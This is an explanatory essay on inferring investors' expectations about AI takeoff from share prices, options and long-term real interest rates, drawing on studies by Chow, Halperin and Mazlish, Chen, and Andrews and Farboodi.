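An investor who sees several possible futures can value a firm in each of them and add up the results:

P = p₁m₁V₁ + p₂m₂V₂ + p₃m₃V₃ + …

Here p is the probability of a scenario and V is the present value of the firm's profits in it. The weight m is how much an extra dollar would matter to the investor in that scenario, relative to how much it would matter if AI made only ordinary progress. It is well below 1 if a takeoff makes investors very rich, because another dollar then adds little to their lives, and above 1 if they lose their jobs and savings in the takeoff.

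In this invented example, two investors value the same firm.

| Scenario | A's probability | Value of the firm to A | A's total | B's probability | Value of the firm to B | B's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary progress | 30% | $2 trillion | $0.6 trillion | 30% | $2 trillion | $0.6 trillion |
| Gradual takeoff | 60% | $8 trillion | $4.8 trillion | 20% | $8 trillion | $1.6 trillion |
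| Abrupt takeoff | 10% | nothing | nothing | 50% | $32 trillion, each dollar counted at a fifth | $3.2 trillion |
| Price | | | $5.4 trillion | | | $5.4 trillion |

Investor A mostly expects a gradual takeoff, while Investor B thinks an abrupt one is as likely as not. Both would pay $5.4 trillion, so nobody could tell from the price which of them set it.

It isn't clear whether m is above or below 1 after a takeoff. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) models a sudden jump in AI productivity that raises the economy's total consumption by half but halves the typical investor's share of it. The investor then consumes 25% less, and in the model an extra dollar matters about three times as much as before. Dividends from AI shares more than triple, so the shares work like insurance. If such a jump has a 1% chance of happening each year, investors in the model pay 26.5 times yearly dividends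 for AI shares and 13.3 times for other shares.

In the example, B gives an abrupt takeoff a 50% chance and values each dollar received in that scenario at 20 cents, which adds $3.2 trillion to B's price. An investor who valued each of those dollars at $3 would add the same amount if they gave an abrupt takeoff a 3.3% chance.

Chen's exact numbers deserve some caution because AI agents wrote nearly all of the paper from Chen's outline and, Chen reports, made minor mathematical errors. But the idea that investors buy shares in new technology to protect themselves against it comes from earlier research by Nicolae Gârleanu, Leonid Kogan and Stavros Panageas.

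### The case against using share prices

In an appendix to their 2023 essay *AGI and the EMH*, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argue that trying to extract expectations about AI from share prices is "simply futile". (AGI is artificial general intelligence, and the EMH is the efficient-market hypothesis, which holds that prices already reflect what investors know.)

The reason they consider most important is that V is zero for every firm if superhuman AI kills everyone. Investors could therefore become much more worried about an abrupt and fatal takeoff without AI shares rising. This seems right, but we can still learn something from share prices about the futures in which people survive, and AI firms could earn a lot in the years before a catastrophe. In Chen's model, extinction risk shrinks the premium on AI shares without removing it. If a fifth of the sudden jumps end in extinction, investors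 pay 1.7 times as much for a dollar of dividends from AI shares as from other shares, instead of twice as much.

Even if AI goes well, its developers may not keep the profits. Chow and colleagues note that OpenAI had promised to cap its investors' returns, and that a government might seize a company with such powerful technology. OpenAI dropped the cap in 2025, but competition could also limit returns. In *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (Roytburg, 2026), Halperin, an economist at the University of Virginia, compares OpenAI and Anthropic to the ride-hailing companies Uber and Lyft, which earn money but far less than Google or Apple. All of these possibilities lower V. They could explain low AI share prices despite an expected takeoff, but not high ones. If investors do fear seizure or fierce competition, they must expect even larger effects from AI to pay today's prices.

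Another objection is that the winners may be unlisted. Even if investors in 2023 had been sure that OpenAI would transform the economy within a year, no share index would have shown it. This is less of a problem now that Anthropic is listed. The Korea Times expects Anthropic's shares to become the benchmark for the sector.

OpenAI is still private, but listed companies own parts of it. In early 2023 a commenter on the appendix tried to use Microsoft's shares as a test. Microsoft was about to invest $10 billion in OpenAI and, according to rumours, could receive up to $105 billion in return. Investors were paying about ten times revenue for Microsoft, so the commenter thought the deal might add $1 trillion, or 60%, to its market value. The shares rose by about 1% when Microsoft announced the investment. Another commenter pointed out that the multiple of ten applies to yearly revenue, while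 the $105 billion would probably arrive over several years. Without the multiple, the payments come to at most about 6% of Microsoft's value, and investors had largely expected the deal anyway. Microsoft was therefore too big for the test to work, and a 1% rise is not surprising, whatever investors thought of OpenAI.

Chow and colleagues' remaining objection is that a takeoff would raise interest rates, which would lower the present value of future profits. Halperin's rule of thumb is that each extra percentage point of growth adds about one point to real interest rates. Suppose a firm's payouts grow with the economy at 4% a year and investors require a return of 8%. The firm is worth 1/(0.08 − 0.04) = 25 times next year's payout. If growth rises to 7% and the required return rises to 11%, the multiple is still 25. If the required return instead rises to 12.5%, the multiple falls to about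 18, so faster growth has made the firm less valuable.

Several commenters replied that we should look at relative prices. A higher discount rate affects all shares, so if chip shares rise compared with the rest of the market, investors probably expect something good for chip makers in particular. This works reasonably well but not perfectly, because fast-growing firms lose more when rates rise. A commenter on another copy of Chow and colleagues' appendix raised the harder problem that nobody knows what Nvidia would be worth if investors ruled out AGI, so there is no baseline for its price. Changes in relative prices are therefore easier to interpret than their levels.

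### Whether Nvidia would profit from a takeoff

Investor A assumes that an abrupt takeoff leaves the firm worthless, and some people believe this about Nvidia. *Finance and AI Timelines*, an essay published in 2025 in response to the AI 2027 scenario, argues that Nvidia would be worthless in a world with AGI. A superintelligent AI might still need TSMC's factories to make its chips, but it could do the work of Nvidia's engineers itself. On this view, investors who pay a high price for Nvidia are betting that AI will be useful enough to create demand for a lot of chips but not capable enough to design them, so a high price would be evidence against an abrupt takeoff.

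"Worthless" seems too strong. Nvidia could use the same AI to design its own chips, and it has other valuable assets, such as software that many developers rely on and a stake in Anthropic. A finished design also takes many months to reach mass production, and Nvidia currently earns over $20 billion a month. But if anyone could design a good chip cheaply, Nvidia would struggle to keep its gross margin around 75%, so the essay may well be right that a takeoff would hurt its shareholders.

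If so, investors who took a takeoff seriously might pay less for Nvidia than its profits seem to justify. The Information reports that UBS HOLT, a valuation model with about 550 clients among professional investors, valued Nvidia at $22 trillion when its market value was $4.46 trillion. The model already assumes that every company's growth fades and its returns fall towards the average, so investors must have expected this to happen much faster at Nvidia or required a higher return on its shares. They may have been worried about chips designed by AI, but fears of ordinary competition or a fall in orders would explain the gap just as well, and investors mention those fears far more often.

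### Laboratories as ordinary large technology companies

*Finance and AI Timelines* also compares three laboratories. Investors then valued OpenAI at $260 billion, Anthropic at $61.5 billion, and Safe Superintelligence, which promises not to sell anything until it has built superintelligence, at $32 billion. The essay suggests that the three had similar chances of building transformative AI but very different chances of becoming the next Alphabet or Meta.

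If that is right, Safe Superintelligence's $32 billion price is what investors would pay for a chance at superintelligence alone, and the other $228 billion of OpenAI's valuation was for an ordinary, if very large, consumer business. The essay supposes that superintelligence would be worth tens or hundreds of trillions of dollars to its owner. If it would be worth $100 trillion, and that sum is not discounted, a price of $32 billion corresponds to a chance of about 0.03%. However, Safe Superintelligence was much smaller than the other two, so its chances may have been worse.

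The essay attributed OpenAI's lead to its brand and number of users. Anthropic has since overtaken OpenAI without a comparable consumer brand. This doesn't mean that investors are now betting on superintelligence, because Anthropic's revenue and valuation grew at about the same pace, as they would for any successful company.

Valuations of more than a trillion dollars are no longer unusual for technology companies. Marketplace's *Anthropic unseats SpaceX as biggest IPO ever* (2026) counts eleven companies in the S&P 500 worth more than that, and puts Apple at $5.1 trillion and Microsoft at $3.8 trillion. Ignoring discounting, an investor who thought superhuman AI was impossible could still justify Anthropic's fully diluted value of $2.2 trillion by giving it a 58% chance of becoming as valuable as Microsoft.

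Investors in Anthropic need only expect AI good enough to sell at a large profit, which could still be far from superhuman. This holds even if Anthropic can't become another Microsoft with today's models. The argument that it can't is that, if progress stopped, rivals would catch up and much of the profit would go to companies that build products on top of the models. Some people doubt this, because they think the leading laboratories would stay ahead by getting more useful work out of the models they have.

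### Chip makers, laboratories, adopters and the firms AI might displace

The share prices of several groups of firms give more information than any single price. The table shows how each group's shares should move relative to the market if investors come to think a given future is more likely.

| Future that becomes more likely | Chip makers | Laboratories | Firms that use AI | Firms AI might displace |
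|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI disappoints | Fall | Fall | Little change | Rise |
| Gradual takeoff | Rise | Rise | Rise | Fall |
| Abrupt takeoff with surviving shareholders | Unclear | Expected winner rises steeply | Unclear | Fall steeply |
| Extinction | No clear change | No clear change | No clear change | No clear change |

The main difference between a gradual takeoff and an abrupt one is that a gradual takeoff gives the firms that use AI years to profit from it.

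Eisfeldt, Schubert and Zhang (2023), in *Generative AI and Firm Values*, measured how investors valued firms whose work generative AI could speed up after OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. They had an OpenAI model judge whether a tool like ChatGPT could at least halve the time needed for each of 19,265 work tasks. They then used millions of online employee profiles to estimate each American company's exposure, meaning how much of its work consisted of tasks that met this standard. In a revised version, they report that a portfolio that bought the most exposed firms and sold short the least exposed ones earned 5% in the two weeks after the release.

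More exposed firms also did better than less exposed firms in the same industry, so this wasn't just a rise in technology shares. Investors apparently expected AI to make existing companies more profitable, and hiring and profits after the release suggest that it did so partly by replacing staff. That fits a gradual takeoff better than an abrupt one.

But the gain was small. Suppose a firm spends 50% of its revenue on wages and keeps 10% as profit. If AI permanently saves it 1% of its wage bill and competitors don't force it to lower its prices, its profit rises by 5%. So investors either expected modest effects or thought competition would force firms to pass most of the savings on to customers.

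In early 2026 investors sold shares in firms that AI might displace. Anthropic released Claude Cowork, an assistant for office work, on 12 January. Within about a week, shares in the tax software company Intuit had fallen 16%, according to The Decoder's *Software stocks see worst start to year since 2022* (2026). At the end of the month Anthropic added plugins for legal work, sales and financial analysis. Outlook Business' *SaaSpocalypse Explained* (2026) estimates the losses that followed at about $285 billion across software, financial services and asset management. Software shares in the S&P 500 fell by more than 26% from late January to April.

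Chip makers were popular with investors because the large cloud companies had committed to buying their products. If investors thought AI was advancing quickly, we would expect chip shares to rise and software shares to fall, as they did.

In January, investors weren't pricing in a quick end for software companies. They were paying 18 times expected yearly earnings for a group of software shares, the lowest multiple on record, down from an average of more than 55 over the previous decade. At a discount rate of 10%, five more years of steady profits are worth only 3.8 times yearly profit, and steady profits forever are worth 10 times. Investors who paid 18 times must have expected growth in at least some futures. If a software company that survives is worth 25 times its earnings, a price of 18 times fits about a one-in-three chance that AI ends a company's profits after five years.

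The fears then faded. *US software stocks hit 2026 highs as AI disruption fears fade* (Sunil, 2026) reports that by 6 October the index was at its highest since November 2025. Analysts had raised their forecast of the industry's 2026 earnings growth from 13.8% to 20.6%. AI models had improved greatly since January, so investors had evidently stopped treating every improvement as bad news for software.

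In November chip shares fell instead, while software shares held up fairly well. 聯合新聞網's *AI行情風水輪流轉…半導體失寵 軟體股反而略勝一籌* (2026) cites data from State Street, which holds securities for large investors, showing that institutions had sold chip shares and bought software shares. Investors had moved towards the first row of the table. That could mean they expected less from AI, or only that they expected fewer data centres after the midterm elections.

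By then investors were also distinguishing sharply between software companies. هيربرت (2026) reports in *أسهم شركات البرمجيات تنجو من تراجع الذكاء الاصطناعي* that the security company CrowdStrike was up 72% for the year, while Salesforce and Adobe were down more than 30% and Intuit was down 58%. Kristina Hooper, chief market strategist at the investment firm Man Group, said that markets don't know who the winners and losers will ultimately be. If investors can change their minds this much in nine months, relative prices at any one time are weak evidence about the next ten years.

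### Options on extreme prices

Investors who agree on the price of a share can still value options on it differently. A call option is the right to buy a share at a fixed price, the strike price, by a certain date. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a share trades at $150. A two-year option with a strike price of $450 costs $3.00, and one with a strike price of $460 costs $2.80. Someone who buys the first and sells the second pays 20 cents. They receive $10 if the share is above $460 when the options expire, and nothing if it is below $450. Investors are therefore paying about 2 cents for each dollar they would receive if the share roughly tripled or more.

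Investors A and B would value this kind of bet differently. A promise of $1 if their firm becomes worth more than $20 trillion is worth nothing to A, who thinks that can't happen, but 10 cents to B, who sees a 50% chance of it and values that dollar at 20 cents. They would probably disagree about the value of a safe bond too, which is why Chow and colleagues prefer to use interest rates.

An option price gives only the probability multiplied by m, the weight investors put on each dollar of the payoff. Ignoring interest, the 2-cent price fits a 2% chance if investors count dollars in full, a 10% chance if they count them at a fifth, and about a 0.7% chance if they count them three times. The weight can also differ between buyers. One commenter on the appendix argued that donors who want to influence AI's development should pay more than others for options on AI shares, because money would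 be most useful to them if a takeoff came soon.

Options on single companies rarely run for more than about three years, so they contain little information about a takeoff in the 2030s. Few people trade options with very high strike prices, so the prices of those options are less reliable. An extreme share price also needn't come from an abrupt takeoff. UBS HOLT, for example, valued Nvidia at about five times its market value without assuming one.

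### Reactions to news about capabilities

News that an abrupt takeoff has become more likely could raise or lower AI share prices. Suppose A raises the probability of an abrupt takeoff from 10% to 20% and lowers the other two probabilities in proportion. A's price falls by 11%, to $4.8 trillion. If B raises it from 50% to 60%, B's price rises by about 4%, to $5.6 trillion. So the direction in which a share moves after such news is some evidence of which kind of investor sets its price, as long as the news is believable and investors didn't already expect it.

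On Sunday, 6 September 2026, Huang announced on X that OpenAI's new model, Astra, had achieved AGI. When markets reopened on Tuesday, CoreWeave rose 15% and SoftBank, a large investor in OpenAI, rose 2%, while Nvidia fell 2%.

These share price moves are weak evidence that investors expect AGI to be good for CoreWeave and bad for Nvidia. Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment bank D.A. Davidson, told Roytburg that investors were responding to OpenAI's return to the lead, so the companies most dependent on OpenAI gained. He thinks traders often sell Nvidia shares just to raise money for other purchases. Huang's announcement also contained little news. OpenAI had already begun to release the model, and Huang had previously declared AGI in March, when Nvidia's shares fell 0.3%. The AI critic Gary Marcus pointed out that Huang has a financial interest in the claim.

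CoreWeave's large debts probably made its reaction look more dramatic. If a company owns data centres worth $100 billion and owes $80 billion, its shares are worth $20 billion. A 3% rise in the value of the data centres adds $3 billion, which is 15% of the value of the shares. So a 15% jump can come from a fairly small change in what investors expect.

Nvidia's fall of 2% was too small to mean much. IBTimes Australia counted 18 days in the year to late November on which its shares moved by more than 5%. The main index of American chip shares fell about 12% on 5 November, according to IBTimes UK, without any important news about what AI can do. Reactions to news would be better evidence if someone compared many firms over several weeks, as Eisfeldt and colleagues did for ChatGPT, and repeated this for many model releases. In their data, the shares of the most and least exposed firms kept moving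 apart for several weeks, so a one-day reaction would have missed part of the effect.

### Which takeoff beliefs fit current prices

Share prices limit the probability investors can assign to some scenarios, even though we can't infer from prices which scenario they expect. A share is never worth less than zero, so no scenario can contribute more than the whole price, and its probability can be at most P/(m × V). The table gives this maximum for Anthropic, using its fully diluted value of $2.2 trillion.

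| Value of Anthropic in the scenario | Dollars counted at a fifth | Dollars counted in full | Dollars counted three times |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 trillion | no limit | 22% | 7% |
| $32 trillion | 34% | 7% | 2% |
| $100 trillion | 11% | 2% | 0.7% |

These limits are generous, because they assume that Anthropic is worth nothing in every other scenario. So it is hard to believe that investors as a group expect a takeoff that makes Anthropic's shareholders $100 trillion richer in today's money, unless they think they would have very little use for the money. People who do expect this should think the shares are extremely cheap. They may be right, since the limits apply to what investors believe, not what will happen.

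Current prices are also hard to reconcile with a belief that AI use is about to stop growing. Anthropic needs much higher sales to justify its valuation, and Nvidia's sales would fall sharply if its customers stopped adding computing power. Investors don't seem to expect AI to replace most software companies within a few years either, given that software shares have recovered.

A gradual takeoff fits current prices easily. So does an abrupt takeoff if it comes after AI firms have earned enough to justify their valuations, if governments take most of the profits, or if nobody survives it. Suppose investors thought there was a 50% chance that AI would kill everyone before Anthropic had paid its shareholders anything. To justify its current price, Anthropic would have to be worth $4.4 trillion in the other half of cases, which is less than Apple is worth today.

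## Checking share prices against interest rates

Investors A and B both valued the same firm at $5.4 trillion, but they would pay different prices for a government bond. Suppose the bond pays $1 in every scenario. To find its value to an investor, we multiply each scenario's probability by the weight the investor puts on a dollar in it, add up the results and discount for the wait. B gives an abrupt takeoff a 50% chance and counts a dollar received after it as 20 cents, while counting dollars in the other scenarios at full value, for a total of 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.60. If A weights dollars the same way, A's total is 0.3 + 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.92, so B would pay about a third less for the bond. Compared with someone who expects only ordinary progress, B demands about 5 percentage points more interest a year on a ten-year bond, and A demands less than 1 point more.

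Chow, Halperin and Mazlish think share prices reveal little about AI, so they look at long-term real interest rates, which are what lenders earn after subtracting expected inflation. A government bond pays the same whichever AI laboratory wins, and whether or not competitors take the winner's profits.

### Why good and catastrophic AI should both raise rates

People who expect to be much richer in ten years have little reason to save, since an extra dollar will mean less to them then than it does now. People who expect to be dead by then also have little reason to save. Both groups lend less and try to borrow more, so the interest rate has to rise until enough people are willing to lend.

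Chow and colleagues give an extreme example. Suppose you think there is a 50% chance that humanity will be extinct next year, and that otherwise your income won't change. If you borrow $10 at no interest, you will repay only $5 on average. Borrowing is worthwhile until the interest rate reaches 100%.

The general relation is

r = ρ + γg + δ

where r is the real interest rate, ρ is impatience, g is the yearly growth of people's consumption and δ is the yearly risk of death. The remaining term, γ, measures aversion to uneven consumption. When γ is 1, an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone who is twice as rich. The table uses a γ of 1 and an impatience of 1% a year.

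| What people expect | Real interest rate |
|---|---|
| 2% growth | 3% |
| 2% growth and a 1% yearly risk of extinction | 4% |
| A 10% chance of 30% growth next year, otherwise 2% | 5.3% |
| 30% growth for certain | 31% |

In the third row, average growth is 4.8%, so the formula would give 5.8%. The exact rate is lower because people who don't know how rich they will be save mostly with the poorer outcome in mind. For example, if γ is 2 and the standard deviation of growth is 10 percentage points, uncertainty lowers the real rate by about 2 points.

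The formula is a poor guide to the level of rates. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) cites values that correspond to a γ between 0.5 and 5. With 2% growth, the real rate could then be anywhere from 2% to 11%. It is safer to estimate how much AI would add to the rate.

To estimate this, they define transformative AI as technology that either raises world growth above 30% a year or causes human extinction. Their 2023 essay used forecasts by the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, which put the yearly chance of transformative AI at 2% until 2030, rising to 4% by the late 2030s. They assumed a 15% chance that it would kill everyone. In their model, the 30-year real interest rate is 2.8% without transformative AI and 5.9% with it.

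The interest rate rises only from 5.8% to 6.3% when the chance of extinction goes from zero to 100%. After twenty years of 30% growth, people would be about 190 times richer, so an extra dollar would be worth almost nothing to them, much as it would be worth nothing if they had died. A high rate would therefore show that investors expect an extreme outcome, but not whether they expect a good or bad one.

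In each example, the interest rate rises by close to the average yearly chance of transformative AI. Cotra's forecasts, which average about 3.3% a year, add 3.1 percentage points to the rate. A 50% chance within ten years, or 6.7% a year, adds 6.5 points, and a 50% chance within five years adds 13 points.

Chow and colleagues point out that their argument works the same way whether growth accelerates before advanced AI or only afterwards, as long as people become much richer before the bond matures. So even a perfect reading of investors' expectations from long-term rates would show roughly when they expect a takeoff, but little about whether they expect it to be gradual or abrupt.

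### Long-term real rates from 2021 to 2026

When Chow and colleagues published their essay in January 2023, long-term real rates were low. The American 30-year real rate ended 2022 at 1.6% and averaged 0.7% over the year. In autumn 2021 the British government had sold a 50-year inflation-linked bond at a real rate of −2.4%. A buyer who held it to the end would get back about 30% of the purchasing power they had lent. Someone who expected either great wealth or extinction would be unlikely to accept this, but British pension funds buy such bonds to match the pensions they owe, largely regardless of their views on growth.

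The authors concluded that investors were "decisively rejecting" transformative AI within ten years. They were less sure that investors were rejecting longer timelines, because a 20% chance of transformative AI by 2043 would have added only 1.1 percentage points to the 30-year rate.

By the end of 2025 that rate had risen to about 2.6%. If AI caused the whole one-point increase, investors had gone from ignoring transformative AI to giving it roughly a 1% chance each year, or 26% over 30 years. But the same rate rose two points in 2022 alone, which Chow and colleagues attributed to inflation, the war in Ukraine and the Federal Reserve's rate increases. A one-point change over three years is therefore unremarkable.

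The Federal Reserve's short-term rate was lower at the end of 2025 than at the end of 2022, so it can't easily explain the later increase. Government borrowing is a better explanation, since the US had added trillions of dollars of debt for investors to absorb. Companies were also borrowing to build data centres, which can push up interest rates even if no one expects a takeoff.

In 2026 Halperin still thought interest rates showed no sign of explosive growth. Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), an interview from March, covers why rates didn't reflect Silicon Valley's expectations. Sumner's *Basil Halperin on eclectically optimal policy* (2026) summarizes Halperin's view that investors don't expect such growth over the next decade or two. The Federal Reserve raised its short-term rate in September, when inflation was again a concern,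 and the long-term real rate may have risen somewhat too. Even a 30-year rate of 3.5% would be far below the 8% or so that a 50% chance of transformative AI within ten years would imply, given a starting rate of 1.6% in 2022.

### Whether rates really follow growth and danger

The argument needs evidence that real interest rates rise when people expect faster growth. Inflation-linked bonds make this easier to test. Their payments rise with prices, so their yield (the return a buyer earns by holding them to maturity) is already a real rate. But the US has issued them only since 1997.

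Chow and colleagues compared ten-year real interest rates in the US, Britain, Australia and Canada with economic growth over the following ten years. On the line they fitted, a real rate one percentage point higher goes with growth about one point higher. For example, the American rate of 1.6% at the end of 2022 corresponds to growth of 2.6% a year, and the British rate of −0.2% to growth of 0.7%. The ten-year periods overlap, so the points on the graph contain much less information than the same number of independent observations would. The American series, which starts in 1999, covers barely two separate decades.

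For the academic paper, they added professional forecasters' ten-year predictions for 89 countries over about 30 years. They calculated real rates by subtracting forecast inflation from the interest on ordinary bonds, and tried to remove the extra interest that lenders charge when a government might default. Real rates were higher where forecasters expected faster growth, and tended to rise when forecasters became more optimistic. They also used bursts of valuable patents, which should raise expected growth for reasons unrelated to interest rates, and again found that rates rose.

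*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) reports that the June 2026 version reaches the same conclusion about growth, and notes that earlier studies had found a weak or even negative relationship between growth and interest rates. Those studies mostly used shorter-term rates or cruder estimates of expected inflation. Central banks raise short-term rates to slow the economy, so high rates and low growth often go together for a year or two.

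This is reasonable evidence for ordinary growth rates, but no forecaster in the sample predicted growth close to 30% a year, so we have to rely on the theory for growth that fast.

The evidence on mortality is weaker, because it concerns individuals. In Malawi, people saved more and spent more on education after a new AIDS therapy raised life expectancy. People who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease, which greatly shortens life, were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. A few studies of the Cold War found that people saved less if they thought nuclear war was more likely. None of this shows that interest rates rise when everyone is in danger, and Chow and colleagues found essentially no research on that question.

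Someone who expects a 50% chance of extinction should save somewhat less than a person who is sure to survive. They still have a good reason not to spend everything, since they would need their savings if they survived. Because of this, some people doubt that anyone would actually save less, and it is unclear whether most people would.

### Bond yields around model releases

Isaiah Andrews of MIT and Maryam Farboodi of Cornell study changes in interest rates, so they don't have to determine what level of rates is right. The July 2026 revision of their paper covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. They measured US government bond yields from 30 trading days before each release to 30 trading days after, and repeated the analysis with 15 days on each side.

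Yields fell around the release of AI models, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. Most readers of Chow and colleagues would have expected them to rise. If a bond's price changes by 20% when rates move by one point, a fall of 0.1 points raises its price by about 2%. Much of the fall came in the two or three weeks before a release, perhaps because outside testers already had access to some of the models.

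To test whether chance could explain this, Andrews and Farboodi drew 5,000 sets of random dates, with the same number in each year as the real ones. After correcting for the number of bonds they tested, they found a 3.9% chance of a movement this large in the shorter window. In the longer window the chance was 13%, which is weak evidence.

They then sorted the releases using Metaculus, a website where people forecast future events. Forecasters moved their median date for general AI earlier around 17 of the releases and later around the other 13. Yields fell clearly only around the first group. The chance of seeing this group's result at random was 0.7% in the shorter window and 4% in the longer one.

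There is still a lot of room for coincidence. Sixteen of the 30 dates are in 2025, so an average trading day that year fell within three or four of the longer windows at once. The paper separates the overlapping effects with a regression that assumes every release has the same kind of effect. Other news interferes too. Anthropic and OpenAI released models on 14 March 2023, four days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed and investors rushed into government bonds. Leaving out any one, two or three dates doesn't change the direction of the result, though leaving out some combinations makes it statistically insignificant.

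The result has at least held up with new data. The first version, *Pricing Transformative AI* (2025), found an average fall of just over 0.12 points. It used only releases from 2023 and 2024, which MIT Sloan counted as 15 dates from five laboratories. But Björkegren (2025), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, found that yields rise around the release of open models, which anyone can download and run. All the flagship models in Andrews and Farboodi's main sample are closed. If both results hold, AI progress as a whole has a smaller effect on yields than Andrews and Farboodi's result suggests.

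Nvidia's shares and the S&P 500 didn't move systematically around the same dates. This is surprising, because we would expect news about AI to affect a company that sells AI chips at least as much as it affects a government bond. Investors may have already expected Nvidia to benefit, or its shares may fluctuate too much for an effect to be visible.

### Why good news about AI might lower rates

In the simplest model, falling yields mean that investors expect slower growth or a lower chance of an extreme outcome, such as extinction or unlimited abundance. Andrews and Farboodi calculate that each release would have lowered expected growth by 0.049 percentage points a year, or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by 0.098 points. Over 30 releases, expected growth would have fallen by about 1.5 points, or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by about 2.9 points.

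Both numbers are hard to believe. A loss of 1.5 points would eliminate most of the growth investors normally expect. The yearly chance of an extreme outcome could fall by 2.9 points only if it was at least 2.9% in 2022, which is hard to reconcile with that year's real rate of 1.6%. Long-term real rates also rose over the three years, so the falls around releases either reversed or were outweighed by other events.

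Andrews and Farboodi found one piece of evidence that a change in extreme risks alone doesn't explain the bond gains. If investors merely thought it less likely that money would become worthless, ordinary and inflation-linked bonds maturing on the same date should gain in the same proportion. Ordinary bonds gained more at long maturities, so something else must have changed, possibly expected inflation. Andrews and Farboodi conclude that investors take seriously the possibility that AI will affect the whole economy, but that the data can't show which effects investors expect.

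Several economists have since suggested why faster growth could come with lower interest rates. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) quotes a paper by Caleb Maresca of New York University, in which growth rises from 2% to 11% while the safe interest rate falls to nearly zero. Much of the gain goes to owners of risky assets, while buyers of safe bonds may lose income. By the formula, a worker who expects to get 2% poorer each year would accept a real rate of 1% − 2% = −1%. A shareholder who expects to get 11% richer each year would borrow at any real rate up to 1% + 11% = 12%.

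Chow and colleagues had anticipated this objection. They replied that prices reflect investors' wishes roughly in proportion to their wealth, so the wishes of the few who become rich would dominate. If shareholders could borrow freely from workers, they would do so until the rate rose. The argument therefore depends heavily on how much people can borrow against gains they haven't made yet, and banks rarely lend against such gains. A year earlier, *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) had found that rates would rise substantially if people's wealth determined how much AI labour they would control. So the same economist can get either answer by changing the assumptions about who benefits from AI and how.

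Ricardo Caballero proposes that AI makes wealthy people wealthier and that they save much of their gains. Kung, Lustig and Paron (2026), in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, suggest that faster growth would raise tax revenue, so investors would consider US government debt safer and accept a lower yield. However, Andrews and Farboodi found no clear change in the cost of insuring that debt against default, which should have fallen if this were the main reason for lower yields. PIMCO, which has a commercial interest in the question because it sells bond funds, mentions both improved public finances and precautionary saving in *Does AI Raise or Lower Neutral Rates?* and thinks AI could support bond prices over the next several years.

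Growth also doesn't necessarily make an extra dollar less valuable. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that growth can take different forms. If it meant only more of today's goods, people would soon have enough of them. But if AI lets people buy things that don't exist yet, such as an extra twenty years of healthy life, they may value an extra dollar more later than they do now. Chow and colleagues accept that extinction risk might then be the only reason for rates to rise.

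### Shares and bonds as insurance against AI

The risk that AI does great harm without killing everyone could also lower interest rates. People save more if they fear they will need the money, and economists usually find that the risk of an ordinary disaster lowers real rates. In the earlier example, the investor who gave an abrupt takeoff a 3.3% chance, and valued a dollar received in it three times as much as a dollar received otherwise, would accept a ten-year rate about 0.6 percentage points lower than without that risk.

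Andrews and Farboodi note that the fear that leads investors in Chen's model to buy AI shares as insurance could also raise the price of bonds. High AI share prices and low interest rates could then both result from investors buying insurance.

But the people who most need this insurance struggle to afford enough of it. Suppose an office worker earns $100,000 a year and fears that AI will halve it. If dividends from AI shares would triple in that case, the worker needs shares that now pay $25,000 a year to make up the loss. Those shares cost about $660,000 at the price in Chen's model, which is 26.5 times yearly dividends. Bonds are less suitable because their payments don't rise when the worker's salary falls.

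### Who would profit from betting on higher rates

Investors who think others underestimate AI can short long-term government bonds. Chow and colleagues calculate that a three-percentage-point rise in real rates would cut the value of a fund holding long inflation-linked bonds by about 60%. They estimate the possible profit across the whole US government bond market at $1 trillion or more. Paul Christiano, who argued for a gradual takeoff, has written that he bet against 30-year bonds.

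The usual objection is that a bet on AI arriving soon would pay out when the money is no longer useful. The winner couldn't collect if AI killed everyone overnight, and would hardly need the money if AI made everyone rich. The bet is worth making only if other investors change their minds while money still matters, so people who expect AI soon might not make it, and prices would then not reflect their beliefs.

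Chow and colleagues reply that a bond's price changes as soon as investors expect a takeoff, which could be years before it happens. To refuse the bet for this reason, someone has to believe that takeoff will be very abrupt and that investors won't see it coming until the end. People who think they will die soon can also borrow now, for instance to fund AI safety research, and benefit even if interest rates never rise.

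I̶n̶ practice, borrowing is difficult.

Few people can borrow for 30 years at close to the government's rate, and lenders want collateral or a steady income. The paper's reply therefore works well against gradualists, who expect years of visible change in which a bet could pay off. It works less well against people who expect an abrupt takeoff, so bond prices probably reflect their view too little.

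A simpler reason not to bet on rates is that investors who believed in AI had a much better way to profit from it. Someone who sold 30-year inflation-linked bonds short at the end of 2022 would have gained roughly 20% over the next three years, before costs, and could have lost as much if the government had borrowed less or inflation had worried investors less. Nvidia's shares rose more than tenfold over the same period. Low interest rates therefore don't show that few investors believed in AI. Large funds that can hold both positions should eventually correct the bond price, but the trade is slow and risky for them too.

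### Reading share prices and interest rates together

In this comparison, long-term real interest rates count as high if they are above about 5%, a level they never reached in the data Chow and colleagues used. AI share prices count as high if only profits much larger than the firms earn now would justify them.

| | Long-term real rates low | Long-term real rates high |
|---|---|---|
| **AI shares high** | Investors expect AI firms to earn a lot without transforming the whole economy soon, or they are insuring themselves against AI | Investors expect AI to make the whole economy grow much faster, or heavy borrowing for data centres has pushed up rates |
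| **AI shares low** | Investors expect little from AI | Investors fear extinction, or expect a takeoff whose profits go to others, or rates are high for reasons unrelated to AI |

Investors' situation in late 2026 matched the top left cell. Anthropic and OpenAI needed much higher profits to justify their valuations, though Nvidia needed hardly any growth at its lowest price in November. Long-term real rates had risen since 2022 but remained well below 5%.

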